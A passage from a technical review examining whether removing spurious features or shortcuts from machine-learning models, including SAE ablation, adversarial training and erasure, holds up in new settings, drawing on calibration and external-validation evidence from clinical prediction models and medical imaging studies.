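By the end, the predictions were 2.7 times too high on average, although the c-statistic varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Predicted risk rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Over the same period, anesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved, which may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients. Age and a recent heart attack are legitimate predictors, so removing spurious features would not have prevented this drift.

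A model can also be miscalibrated from its first use in a new hospital. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* presents a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist radioiodine treatment. On patients from another center, the model had an AUC of nearly 0.90, but its O:E ratio was 0.613. Its calibration slope was 0.304, which means that differences between patients in predicted log odds were about three times too large.

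Many studies would not have detected any of this. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) cites a review of 78 external validation studies, 68% of which did not report calibration. More recently, *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict sepsis after abdominal surgery, found an explicit calibration analysis in only 9 of 45 studies.

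A single correction for all hospitals may not be enough either. Riley, Ensor and colleagues describe a model for blood clots in the leg that was tested in 12 studies. On average it predicted almost exactly the right number of cases, with an expected-to-observed ratio of 1.02. But the 95% prediction interval, the range expected for the ratio in a new population, ran from 0.38 to 2.72. Recalibration therefore needs local data, because a model with almost no average error can still be far off at any one hospital.

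### Comparing removal with recalibration

Ablation can shift a model's outputs up or down even when it removes exactly the right feature. In the two-cue example, the classifier adds or subtracts 1.39 for the core cue and 2.20 for the spurious cue, on the log-odds scale. An SAE latent usually works differently, since it is zero when the property is absent and positive when it is present. Suppose a latent f is 1 when the spurious cue is positive and 0 when it is negative. The same classifier is then

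L = ±1.39 − 2.20 + 4.39f

Setting f to zero makes the classifier treat every case as if the spurious cue were negative, rather than making it neutral about the cue. When half the cases are positive, the classifier predicts probabilities of 31% and 2.7% where the true ones are 80% and 20%. Its c-statistic is 0.80, as it should be after the removal, but it labels every case negative, so its accuracy is 50%. Setting f to its average of 0.5 instead gives the correct 80% and 20%. In a deep network, later layers can respond to the edit in more complicated ways, so even setting a feature to its average may shift the outputs.

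A researcher who looked only at accuracy could conclude that the zero ablation had failed, when adding a constant would fix it. The opposite mistake is also possible, because at a hospital where the original model overestimates risk, an ablation that happens to lower all predictions will improve calibration whether or not the feature was spurious. In the example, the zero-ablated classifier would be perfectly calibrated in a setting with 10% positive cases, but only because two errors cancel out.

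In the SHIFT experiment, retraining after the zero ablation also refit the classifier's intercept, so some of the rise in accuracy from 88.5% to 93.1% may have come from undoing a shift in the outputs rather than from better use of the remaining features. Reporting the c-statistic before and after retraining would help separate the two.

A fair test of removal must therefore compare the edited model with one that has been recalibrated but not otherwise edited. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for the two-cue example when half the cases are positive.

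| Spurious cue right in the target | Original | Original, recalibrated | Spurious cue removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.160 |
| 70% | 0.185 | 0.165 | 0.160 |
| 50% | 0.296 | 0.226 | 0.160 |

When the spurious cue is right 70% of the time, removing the feature improves the score by 0.025, but recalibration alone achieves about four fifths of that. When the cue is right 50% of the time, recalibration alone achieves about half of the improvement from removal. Without the recalibration results in the middle column, a researcher would credit the whole improvement to removing the feature.

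The edited model should also be recalibrated, because ablation may have shifted its outputs. This gives four models to compare, the original and the edited one, each with and without recalibration. Both recalibrations should use the same cases from the new setting, and all four models should then be tested on a separate set of cases from that setting. If the edited model still performs better after both have been recalibrated, the removal has done something that a two-parameter correction can't.

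### Language models that give no probability

A language model that answers in words may not give a probability. To assess its calibration, researchers must choose an event, usually that the answer is correct, and a way to get a probability for it. They can read the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, or ask it to state its confidence. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) instead trains a classifier on the model's activations to predict whether the answer is correct, and uses the classifier's probability as the confidence. Calibration then means, for example, that about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are correct.

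These methods can give different results for the same model, so researchers should choose one before removing a feature. Some behaviors also lack an obvious event whose predicted probability can be compared with how often it occurs. For example, if removing a feature makes a model flatter users less often, that change alone is not evidence about the model's calibration.

Several experiments from 2026 edited activations and measured the effect on confidence. They targeted confidence itself rather than a spurious feature, so they show that an edit can change calibration but not how removing a shortcut usually affects it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) suppressed a direction linked to overconfidence at different strengths, in six combinations of model and dataset. ECE and the Brier score improved at first, but in most combinations they leveled off or got worse as suppression increased further.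 The best strength was intermediate, so a developer would have to tune it and then test the result on new data.

Edits can also change how often a model answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separated high from low confidence. The model declined to answer 66.5% of questions under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence. If removing a feature also changes how often a model answers, comparing accuracy on answered questions is misleading, because the original and edited models have answered different questions. Researchers should report how many questions each model answered, and also compare confidence and accuracy on the questions that both answered.

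A direction that seems to represent confidence might only track cautious wording. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked for this by having another language model search the answers, which were mostly a few tokens long, for hedging words such as "maybe". The model found none, so hedging in the answers could not explain the effect of steering.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used steering to correct a model's stated confidence directly. Before the model began to answer a question, a probe used the model's activations to estimate the probability of a correct answer. The researchers then steered the model's stated confidence toward that estimate. ECE, measured against the model's actual accuracy over 50 attempts per question, fell to between a quarter and a seventh of its original value. But a developer could also show users the probe's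 estimate and leave the language model unedited. Like the recalibrated original classifier, this is a baseline that steering would have to beat to justify the edit on grounds of calibration.

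## How often do gains found during development disappear in new clinical settings?

Removal studies usually report a gain on data close to what the researchers used to develop their method. Medicine has decades of evidence on what happens to good early results in new settings. Researchers have checked thousands of times whether a clinical model's own performance falls, but there is much less evidence on how often its advantage over an alternative disappears. The evidence on advantages is more relevant to removal studies, because they claim that the edited model does better than the original.

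### Most models never get an external test

*External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues, 2015) reports that only 32 of 127 newly published models had been externally validated. Two reviews of cardiovascular models found somewhat higher shares. *Prediction models for cardiovascular disease risk in the general population* (2016) covers models that predict a first illness. *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) covers a registry that also includes models for people who are already ill.

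| Review | Models | Tested externally | Tested by independent researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siontis and colleagues | 127 | 32 (25%) | 22 (17%) |
| General-population review | 363 | 132 (36%) | 70 (19%) |
| Wessler and colleagues | 1,382 | 575 (42%) | – |

The tests are also very unevenly spread across models. Wessler and colleagues found 94 tests of one version of EuroSCORE, a heart-surgery model, and none of 807 other models. Models developed on larger samples were more likely to have been tested. The failure rates below therefore cover only models that someone chose to test, and nobody knows how the rest would have done.

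### How far does performance fall?

In the tests that Siontis and colleagues found, the median change in AUC was −0.05. AUC fell by at least 0.03 in 19 models and rose by that much in none. Chance alone should have produced about as many large rises as large falls.

Wessler and colleagues examined far more tests. The median c-statistic was 0.77 in development and 0.73 in external validation. Of the 1,685 tests with a reported c-statistic, 1,333 (79%) came out below the development figure. The baseline for that share is 50%, since about half of all retests would come out lower even if nothing had changed.

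They also measured the loss as a share of the model's distance from guessing:

change = (new c − development c) / (development c − 0.5)

A model that falls from 0.80 to 0.65 has lost half of its discrimination by this measure. The median loss was 11.1%, and it was larger when the new patients were less similar to the original ones. Clinicians graded the similarity of each pair of populations on criteria such as where the patients were recruited, how they were treated and in which years. The median loss was 3.7% for closely related populations, 9.0% for related ones and 17.2% for distantly related ones. The closely related group includes tests on a later or otherwise non-random part of the same dataset, so such tests likely understate the loss in less similar populations.

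Models also tend to score higher when their developers help test them. In *External validation of multivariable prediction models* (2014), the review of 78 validation studies mentioned earlier, the average c-statistic was 0.78 when the developers took part and 0.72 when independent researchers ran the test. The developers may have picked easier populations, or published only the tests that went well. Wessler and colleagues found a similar gap after adjusting for how related the populations were. Discrimination fell by 9.8 percentage points less in tests published in the same article as the model than in tests by unconnected researchers.

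A single test gives little information, however. In the 94 tests of EuroSCORE, the c-statistic ranged from 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.90. Some of that spread is noise from small samples. The median external test in the registry had 861 patients, of whom 68 had the event the model was supposed to predict. By a standard approximation, a c-statistic of 0.73 from a sample like that has a 95% interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.80. That interval is wider than the typical drop, which is detectable only because there are so many tests.

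### Rerunning 104 models on trial data

Published tests may overrepresent good results. Van Calster and colleagues warn that when journals require an external validation in every development paper, researchers may report one good result from one setting. Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, avoided this selection by running the tests themselves. They tried to apply 674 published models to patient data from 17 clinical trials. Most models needed a variable that the trials had not recorded, which left 104 models and 158 tests.

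As mentioned earlier, the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.64. The median model lost 49% of its discrimination, more than four times the loss in the published tests. But trials enroll a narrower range of patients than ordinary hospitals treat, which alone makes patients harder to rank by risk.

A model's c-statistic can fall substantially in a new setting even when its predicted risks remain correct. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 10% risk and half have a 40% risk. A model that predicts both correctly has a c-statistic of 0.70. If a trial instead admits patients with risks of 20% and 30%, again half of each, a model that predicts these risks correctly has a c-statistic of only 0.57, because the patients' risks differ less.

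Gulati and colleagues separated this effect from faults in the models by calculating the c-statistic each model would have had in the trial if all its predicted risks were correct. The median was 0.68. By their definition, the drop from 0.76 to 0.68 comes from case mix (the range of patients), and the further drop to 0.64 comes from faults in the models.

The earlier estimate that case mix explains about a third of the drop comes from Van Calster and colleagues. They treat the 0.68 as the external result after adjustment, which swaps the share of the drop due to case mix with the rest. The medians suggest that case mix explains about two thirds, and Gulati and colleagues put it at about half. The figures differ partly because only some of the models had a published development score, so the medians don't all describe the same models.

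The split also varied by disease. For models of heart attack and unstable angina, the c-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and correct predictions would have given 0.71, so almost nothing was wrong with the models' ranking. For models that predict heart disease in healthy people, Gulati, Brazil and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Prediction Models for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*, found a drop from 0.77 to 0.63, with about half of it due to faults in the models. (The two analyses share many models, so this isn't independent evidence.)

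Calibration was also poor. The median calibration slope was 0.64, which means the predictions were usually too extreme. The slope was lower for distantly related populations (0.59) than for related ones (0.77). The typical gap between predicted and observed risk was about half the outcome rate. For example, if 10% of patients had a heart attack, predictions were off by about 5 percentage points on average.

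### One covid-19 model in 24 cohorts

Most models in these reviews have been tested once or never, so the reviews mix differences between models with differences between places. Results for a single model show the differences between places more clearly. Van Calster and colleagues report how the Wang model, which predicts whether a patient with covid-19 will die in hospital, performed in 24 cohorts from 16 countries, of 25 to 25,056 patients each.

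| Measure | Ideal | Pooled result | 95% prediction interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c-statistic | 1 | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1 | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

A hospital considering this model could be fairly sure that the model's predictions would be too extreme, because the whole interval for the slope lies below 1. It could not know whether they would be too high or too low on average. The true number of deaths might be a quarter of the predicted number in one hospital and almost double it in another. A developer could shrink the predictions to partly correct the slope for all hospitals in advance, but could not correct the average in advance.

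### Does an advantage over the alternative survive?

None of these falls in performance shows that a different model would have done better. If a new model outperforms an old one during development and both then drop by 0.05, the new one is still the better choice. But of the 33 articles in the 2014 review that both developed a model and tested it on separate data, 26 did not compare it with any existing model.

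The simplest alternative is to use no model and treat either everyone or no one. A model can't have a lower net benefit than the better of these two policies in a population it is calibrated for. Gulati and colleagues checked whether this held in the new populations, for treatment thresholds between half and twice the outcome rate (5% to 20% if 10% of patients have the outcome). The table gives the share of 132 tests in which the model had a lower net benefit than the better of the two policies.

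| Version of the model | Threshold at half the outcome rate | At the outcome rate | At twice the outcome rate | Anywhere in the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 55% | 8% | 44% | 91% |
| Intercept updated | 49% | 0% | 40% | 73% |
| Intercept and slope updated | 19% | 0% | 20% | 53% |
| All coefficients refitted | 17% | 0% | 22% | 48% |

The 91% counted as harmful includes every model that falls below the simple policy at any point in the range, even slightly. This criterion is so strict that 48% of the models in the last row counted as harmful even though they had been refitted to the same patients they were tested on. The difference between the first row and the last is therefore a better measure of the harm from moving to a new population than the 91% alone.

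The decision threshold matters more than the overall figure. When the threshold equals the outcome rate, treatment is a close call for the average patient, so even weak information helps. At that threshold, 92% of the published models did no harm. At thresholds further from the outcome rate, most patients clearly should or shouldn't be treated, and a badly calibrated model mainly adds mistakes.

### A gap that closed on the same patients

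Comparing two models' published scores is a poor substitute for testing them on the same patients. In *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026) tested the models that British, European and American guidelines recommend for predicting heart disease and stroke. In the developers' own validations, the British model, QRISK3, had a c-statistic of 0.858 for men, and the American model, PREVENT, had 0.757, an apparent lead of 0.10 for QRISK3.

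Kastrati and colleagues then ran all three models on about 300,000 participants of the UK Biobank, a long-running health study. For men, all three had AUCs between 0.681 and 0.695, so no model could be ahead by more than 0.014. For women the range was 0.709 to 0.747. The earlier gap was never a real comparison, because each developer had used different patients and a different definition of heart disease. All three models also overestimated risk, especially in older people. (The European model's developers had used UK Biobank data, so the researchers also tested a version fitted without it.)

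### AI models against doctors

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence on whether AI models keep their advantage over practitioners in new settings. It covers 171 studies of models that were approved or already in clinical use, with 209,772 patients. In the country or city where developers had built the model, the AI was right 82.9% of the time, 5.6 percentage points more often than practitioners (77.3%). Elsewhere, the AI was right 74.1% of the time, 2.2 points less often than practitioners (76.3%).

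Practitioners did almost equally well in both groups of studies, which suggests that the cases from elsewhere weren't much harder and that the AI models generalized poorly. But the two groups contain different models, diseases and patients, so the comparison doesn't show any single model losing its lead. Chen and colleagues also tested the gap in each group separately, and the AI's deficit of 2.2 points could easily be chance (P = 0.45), so the AI may have been slightly behind, level or still somewhat ahead.

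Practitioners were right 77.8% of the time across all studies, which is higher than their average in either group. Some comparisons must therefore belong to neither group, and the result depends on how the researchers sorted them. The study is good evidence that an advantage found in the development setting can't be assumed in new settings, but weak evidence about how often it disappears.

### Two versions of a sepsis model

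The best evidence on whether one model's lead over another survives comes from a commercial model that Epic, a maker of hospital record software, released in 2018. It warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 27,697 patients and found an AUC of 0.63, much lower than the company had reported. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several external tests.

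Part of the gap with Epic's own figures comes from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic identified cases by billing codes, which his team considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, though he didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong. A score can fall in a new study because the researchers define the outcome differently.

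Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The second version was better in all four systems and on every measure.

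The second version kept its advantage, but the size of its lead varied a lot. Where the first version scored 0.65, the second scored at least 0.82, a lead of 0.17 or more. Where the first scored 0.84, the second scored at most 0.92, a lead of 0.08 or less. A hospital that expected the average lead could have gained less than that, although it would still have been right to switch.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about new settings. Each health system had tuned the second version on its own past patients before using it, so it is unclear whether the untuned version would have kept its lead. The second version was also the one sending alerts, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture. The researchers used those orders to identify sepsis, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was. But they found that sepsis rates had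 not changed since the switch, which makes a large effect from the alerts unlikely.

Even after local tuning, the cutoffs didn't transfer between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to act on scores of 14 and above, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use a cutoff of 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's cutoff.

The study also doesn't show why the second version did better. Epic changed the type of model and added local tuning, and Wong, Currey and colleagues suspect that the first version performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Such orders mean that a doctor already suspects an infection, so they resemble the chest drain in the X-ray examples. But the second version's better results don't show that changing how the model used this cue caused the improvement.

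### How far does the clinical record apply to feature removal?

Some of the clinical drops come from developing models on too few events, a problem that feature removal may not share. The models in the registry that Wessler and colleagues used were developed on a median of 165 events, or about 22 for each predictor in the final formula, not counting predictors that the developers had tried and dropped. A formula fitted to so few events picks up accidents of the sample and would do worse on new patients even at the same hospital. Weak methods also matter, since Venema and colleagues (2021) found that models rated at high risk of bias on a standard checklist of design and analysis flaws ranked patients less well on new data.

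A large development sample doesn't prevent a drop in performance. QRISK3 was developed with data on 3.9 million men, so overfitting can hardly explain why its c-statistic fell from 0.858 to below 0.70 in the UK Biobank. Much of that drop is probably due to differences in case mix.

Feature removal can also overfit. Researchers who ablate latents usually leave the rest of the network unchanged, but they often choose the layer, the threshold and the number of latents by looking at results. If removing latents had no real effect at any of twelve layers, and the errors in the measured gains were independent, the best layer would still appear to help by 1.6 standard errors on average. Joseph and colleagues' gain on the celebrity photographs was the best of twelve layers, so some shrinkage in a repeat would be unsurprising. Running the edited and original models on the same images doesn't remove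 this bias, because the reported gain is still the largest of the twelve.

Testing both models on the same cases does have a real advantage, since many differences between hospitals affect both. If one hospital's X-rays are blurry, both scores fall and the difference may stay the same. How much this helps depends on how closely the two scores move together. If both vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of σ and their correlation is ρ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

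σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

When the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, their difference varies less than half as much as either score. At a correlation of 0.5 it varies as much as either one, and below that it varies more.

For feature removal, the correlation could well be low. In the two-cue example, the original classifier's accuracy equals q, the share of cases in which the spurious cue is right, while the edited classifier's accuracy is always 80%. If q varies between 50% and 90% across hospitals, the gain from removal varies between +30 and −10 points, exactly as widely as the original's accuracy. Comparing the two models cancels out differences in case difficulty but not differences in how the spurious cue behaves, because only the original uses it. The gain at one hospital therefore predicts the gain at another less well when removal has a larger effect.

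The lessons that carry over best don't depend on how a model was made. The QRISK3 and PREVENT figures show that scores from different populations aren't comparable, and this applies to edited networks as well as risk formulas. In both fields, researchers testing their own method can choose a flattering dataset. The effect of distance from the development data probably applies to both fields too, so a gain on a rebalanced version of that data should be treated like a result from a closely related population.

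These rates, including the median AUC drop of 0.05, describe clinical formulas and don't apply to interpretability interventions, for which no comparable figures appear to exist. Someone could produce them by adapting Gulati and colleagues' method, collecting published feature removals and rerunning each on data from another source. This might be easier than it was for the 674 heart models, most of which couldn't be rerun because the new data lacked a variable they needed. An edited network needs only the text or image itself.

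## Does removing a shortcut at one hospital help at others?

In the largest test of shortcut removal across hospitals, chest X-ray models that held less information about patients' age, sex and race tended to have more equal error rates between groups at other hospitals. But the evidence is much weaker than the published P values suggest, and it concerns fairness between groups rather than better diagnosis overall.

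### One training hospital and five external datasets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues ran this test in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They studied demographic shortcuts, where a model uses signs of a patient's age, sex or race in place of signs of disease. For example, if older patients in the training data have enlarged hearts more often, a model can raise its enlarged-heart score for any X-ray that looks like an older patient's. It will then tend to miss enlarged hearts in young patients.

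They trained networks on X-rays from a Boston hospital. Three of the tasks were to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs (effusion) and a collapsed lung, and the fourth was to recognize X-rays with no finding at all. The attributes were age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. With six training algorithms, 12 sets of hyperparameters (choices such as the learning rate) and three random seeds, this makes

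4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3 = 3,456 models

The researchers then tested the models on five other datasets. They report 42 external settings, each a combination of a dataset, a task and an attribute. The last column of the table shows where those 42 must come from, given the diseases and attributes each dataset records.

| Dataset | Place | Images | No finding | Collapsed lung | Settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
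| MIMIC-CXR (training) | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 3.4% | – |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 8.7% | 16 |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | 4.7% | 8 |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | – | 28.4% | 2 |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 34.9% | 0.3% | 8 |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 41.2% | 0.7% | 8 |

The fairness measure was the gap between two groups in the rate of the more dangerous error, which is missing a disease or calling a sick patient healthy. With ordinary training, the gap between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 reached 30 percentage points on some tasks, even on data from the training hospital.

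### How adversarial training removes an attribute

Yang and colleagues used a logistic regression probe on each model's activations to measure how much demographic information they encoded. Models with higher probe scores also had larger fairness gaps at the source. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the no-finding task and 0.59 for sex in the collapsed-lung task. This doesn't show that the encoded information caused the gaps, because the models also differed in algorithm and hyperparameters, which could affect both the encoding and the gaps.

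One of the six algorithms was ordinary training. Two others gave more weight to underrepresented or badly served groups, and one averaged the network's weights over the course of training. The remaining two removed the attribute. The better known of these is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), a form of the adversarial training described earlier. A disease classifier and an attribute classifier both work from the activations of a shared encoder. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, write its objective as

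loss = L_disease − λ L_attribute

L_disease and L_attribute are the two classifiers' prediction errors, and λ sets how much weight removing the attribute gets relative to predicting the disease. The encoder minimizes the combined loss, while the attribute classifier minimizes L_attribute.

A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the attribute classifier lets both learn at once. The layer passes activations forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradients on the way back, so an encoder update that would have helped the attribute classifier hurts it instead.

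The second removal algorithm, conditional DANN, does the same separately among patients with the same diagnosis. This difference matters when a disease is more common in one group than in another.

### Fairness at the source and its cost in calibration

Removal worked well on data from the training hospital. For enlarged hearts, ordinary models had a gap of 20 points between the youngest and oldest groups. DANN, which removes age information, closed the gap with a similar AUROC. GroupDRO did too, and it only changes how much each group counts during training, so closing the gap did not require removing age information.

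In the no-finding task, models with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration error between groups. The correlations ranged from −0.45 for sex and race combined to −0.85 for age.

For example, suppose a disease affects 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones, and a model flags 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy in both groups. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but 63% of the older patients it flags are sick, compared with 31% of the younger ones, so no single probability of disease can be right for flagged patients in both groups.

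Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, work out what each kind of removal implies. If DANN fully succeeds, the activations have the same distribution in both groups, so the model flags the same share of each. If it flags 20% of both groups in the example, it must miss at least 10 of every 100 older patients and falsely flag at least 10 of every 100 younger ones. Whatever share it flags, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference in disease prevalence between the groups. Conditional DANN avoids this and equalizes the error rates, but then calibration must differ between the groups.

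Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of removal on CheXpert. They used a different algorithm and dropped half of the women with the disease from the data. The table gives their results for edema (fluid in the lungs). Recalibration would add a constant to the log odds for each sex, and the last column is the difference between the two constants.

| Training | AUROC for edema | AUROC of sex probe | Gap in error rates | Gap in calibration intercept |
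| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Sex removed overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Sex removed within each diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

A gap of 0.80 is large. If a predicted risk of 20% were correct for one sex, the actual risk for the other sex at that same prediction would be about 36%.

In the second row, the gap in error rates shrank, even though removing all information about sex should keep the error rates from being equal. The removal was incomplete, since a probe could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.62. On Dutch census records, where removal lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.52, the gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits because their methods only reduced the demographic information. They recommend keeping only as much of it as accurate prediction needs, rather than trying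 to remove it all.

### What carried over to other hospitals

A model's overall AUROC in Boston predicted its AUROC elsewhere well, but its fairness in Boston did not predict its fairness elsewhere well. For each of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues correlated the models' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps on external data. The correlation was negative for five pairs and weakly positive (below 0.5) for three. For effusion and age, it was 0.98, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50.

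Source fairness was therefore a reasonable guide for about half of the pairs, but a developer without external data can't tell which half a new task belongs to.

A model that is fair in one setting can become unfair in another if the change affects one group more than another. One no-finding model that Yang and colleagues trained at Stanford called sick patients healthy at rates that differed by only 0.1 percentage points between men and women. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points.

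Changes in how common a disease is can have the same effect. Parikh and colleagues prove that when only prevalence changes, fairness achieved by removal within each diagnosis carries over to the new population, but fairness achieved by overall removal doesn't. This favors conditional DANN over DANN. However, hospitals also differ in their scanners and in how sick their patients are, so even conditional DANN isn't guaranteed to stay fair at a new hospital.

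Yang and colleagues next looked for a better way to choose a model using only source data. They considered only models whose source AUROC was within 5% of the best ordinary model's. In each of the 42 settings, they compared the chosen model's fairness gap with that of the oracle, the fairest model on the external data. Choosing the model with the lowest probe accuracy gave a gap closer to the oracle's than choosing the model with the smallest source gap. When they instead took each algorithm's fairest model on the source data, DANN's gap was closest to the oracle's on average.

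These results are consistent with the unreliable correlations. A model can have a small source gap because several errors happen to cancel out at the source hospital, and they may not do so elsewhere. If a model holds little information about age, a change in the link between age and disease should affect its predictions less.

### Why the P values overstate the evidence

The article reports P = 1.86 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN's advantage over ordinary training, from a one-tailed rank-sum test. The test pools the values from both methods, ranks them, and calculates how often chance alone would separate the methods at least as well.

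The 42 settings can't produce such a small P value. With 42 values per method, P can't fall below about 6 × 10⁻²⁵, the probability that every DANN value beats every ordinary one by chance. The test must have used many more values, probably the 1,000 bootstrap replicates that the researchers computed for each method, although the article doesn't state this.

A bootstrap replicate is an average recalculated after redrawing the same data at random with replacement. Replicates are useful for estimating uncertainty, but they aren't new observations, and a computer can produce any number of them. With 1,000 per method, the reported P value means DANN had the better average in about 80% of pairs of replicates. With 100 replicates, the same 80% would give a P value of about 10⁻¹³, and with 10,000 it would be below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

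The 80% is more informative. If the two averages varied independently, it would correspond to a one-tailed P value of about 0.2, which is weak evidence. A test that compared the methods setting by setting might give a stronger result, because both methods were evaluated on the same patients, but the article doesn't report such a test.

The same calculation applies to the rules for choosing a model. Choosing by lowest probe accuracy beat choosing by source fairness with P = 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴, which corresponds to winning in about 76% of pairs. Choosing by lowest probe AUROC, which should be nearly the same rule, gave P = 1.95 × 10⁻¹², or about 59% of pairs.

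The 42 settings also amount to far fewer than 42 independent tests, because they come from only four places (NIH and SIIM are both from Bethesda). CheXpert supplies 16 of them, including all eight that involve race. Some settings are very noisy. VinDr has only about 44 images of collapsed lungs, so one missed patient can change the rate for men or women by several points.

The test still has real strengths. The new hospitals were real, and every algorithm had the same number of tuning runs. As evidence for removing internal features, it has three gaps:

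- The main outcome was the difference between groups, which can also shrink because the better-served group does worse.
- The researchers chose age, sex and race in advance and had labels for them, whereas SHIFT relies on a person to recognize a spurious feature among latents.
- DANN retrained the whole network instead of editing a finished one.

### Erasing demographics from a finished model

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) came closer to the interpretability experiments. They used LEACE to erase age, sex and race from the activations of two frozen image models, then trained small disease classifiers on the edited activations. Using CheXpert, they measured how much more often a classifier classified sick patients as healthy in each age group than in the largest age group.

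For patients under 40, this gap fell from 16.7 to 5.4 points with one model and from 13.6 to 10.1 with the other, while AUROC fell by 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. But with the first model, the gap for patients over 80 changed from −2.7 to +3.5 points, so the classifiers began to miss disease more often in this group than in the largest one.

Askari and Golnari didn't test the erased models at a second hospital, but they trained ordinary classifiers on NIH data and found small gaps that followed a different pattern. An erasure that corrects a model's errors at Stanford may therefore have little to correct at the NIH.

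Erasure usually lowers accuracy, which could mean that the model had relied on a shortcut or that the erasure also removed signs of disease. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish the two. On NIH X-rays, erasing age and sex lowered the AUROC for enlarged hearts and effusion by 0.013 to 0.026. Sharma then paired each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that neither attribute could help predict the disease. After retraining on these pairs, erasing age and sex lowered the AUROC no more than erasing randomly reassigned ages and sexes did, to within 0.005.

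So the demographic information had helped only because age and sex predicted disease in this dataset. Erasing it could still lower accuracy wherever age and sex predict disease, as with the partly causal features discussed earlier.

### Removing the hospital's own signature

In pathology, the main shortcut is the hospital. Laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners, and these differences show up in the activations of pathology foundation models, which turn microscope images into features for other classifiers. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten such models. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the medical center could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy from all but one of them, and the models often made mistakes by confusing images from the same center.

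Researchers have since reduced this signal, and they often measure success with a robustness index, which is high when an image's nearest neighbors in activation space share its tissue type rather than its hospital. The usual benchmark covers 34 medical centers, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) raised the index for every model it tested, by 0.048 to 0.366.

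That is broader than most tests of removal, but the index measures how the model arranges images internally, not how many diagnoses are right. A related measure of how consistently neighboring images share a class fell slightly for every model on one of the benchmark's datasets.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, measured diagnoses instead. They trained classifiers on slides from two centers and gradually strengthened the link between center and diagnosis, from none to the strongest possible. The test slides had no such link. They then tried to remove the center signal with ComBat, a method from genetics that shifts and rescales each center's activations to make them alike across centers.

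Across 48 combinations of model, classifier and dataset, ComBat lowered average performance in 34 and raised it in 14, with a mean change of −0.63 percentage points. Results varied so much by dataset that success on one was a poor guide to success on another. ComBat helped in 9 of 12 combinations on one set of breast cancer slides and in 1 of 12 on another. Both centers in each dataset also supplied training slides, so the experiment tested a constructed shift rather than performance at a new hospital.

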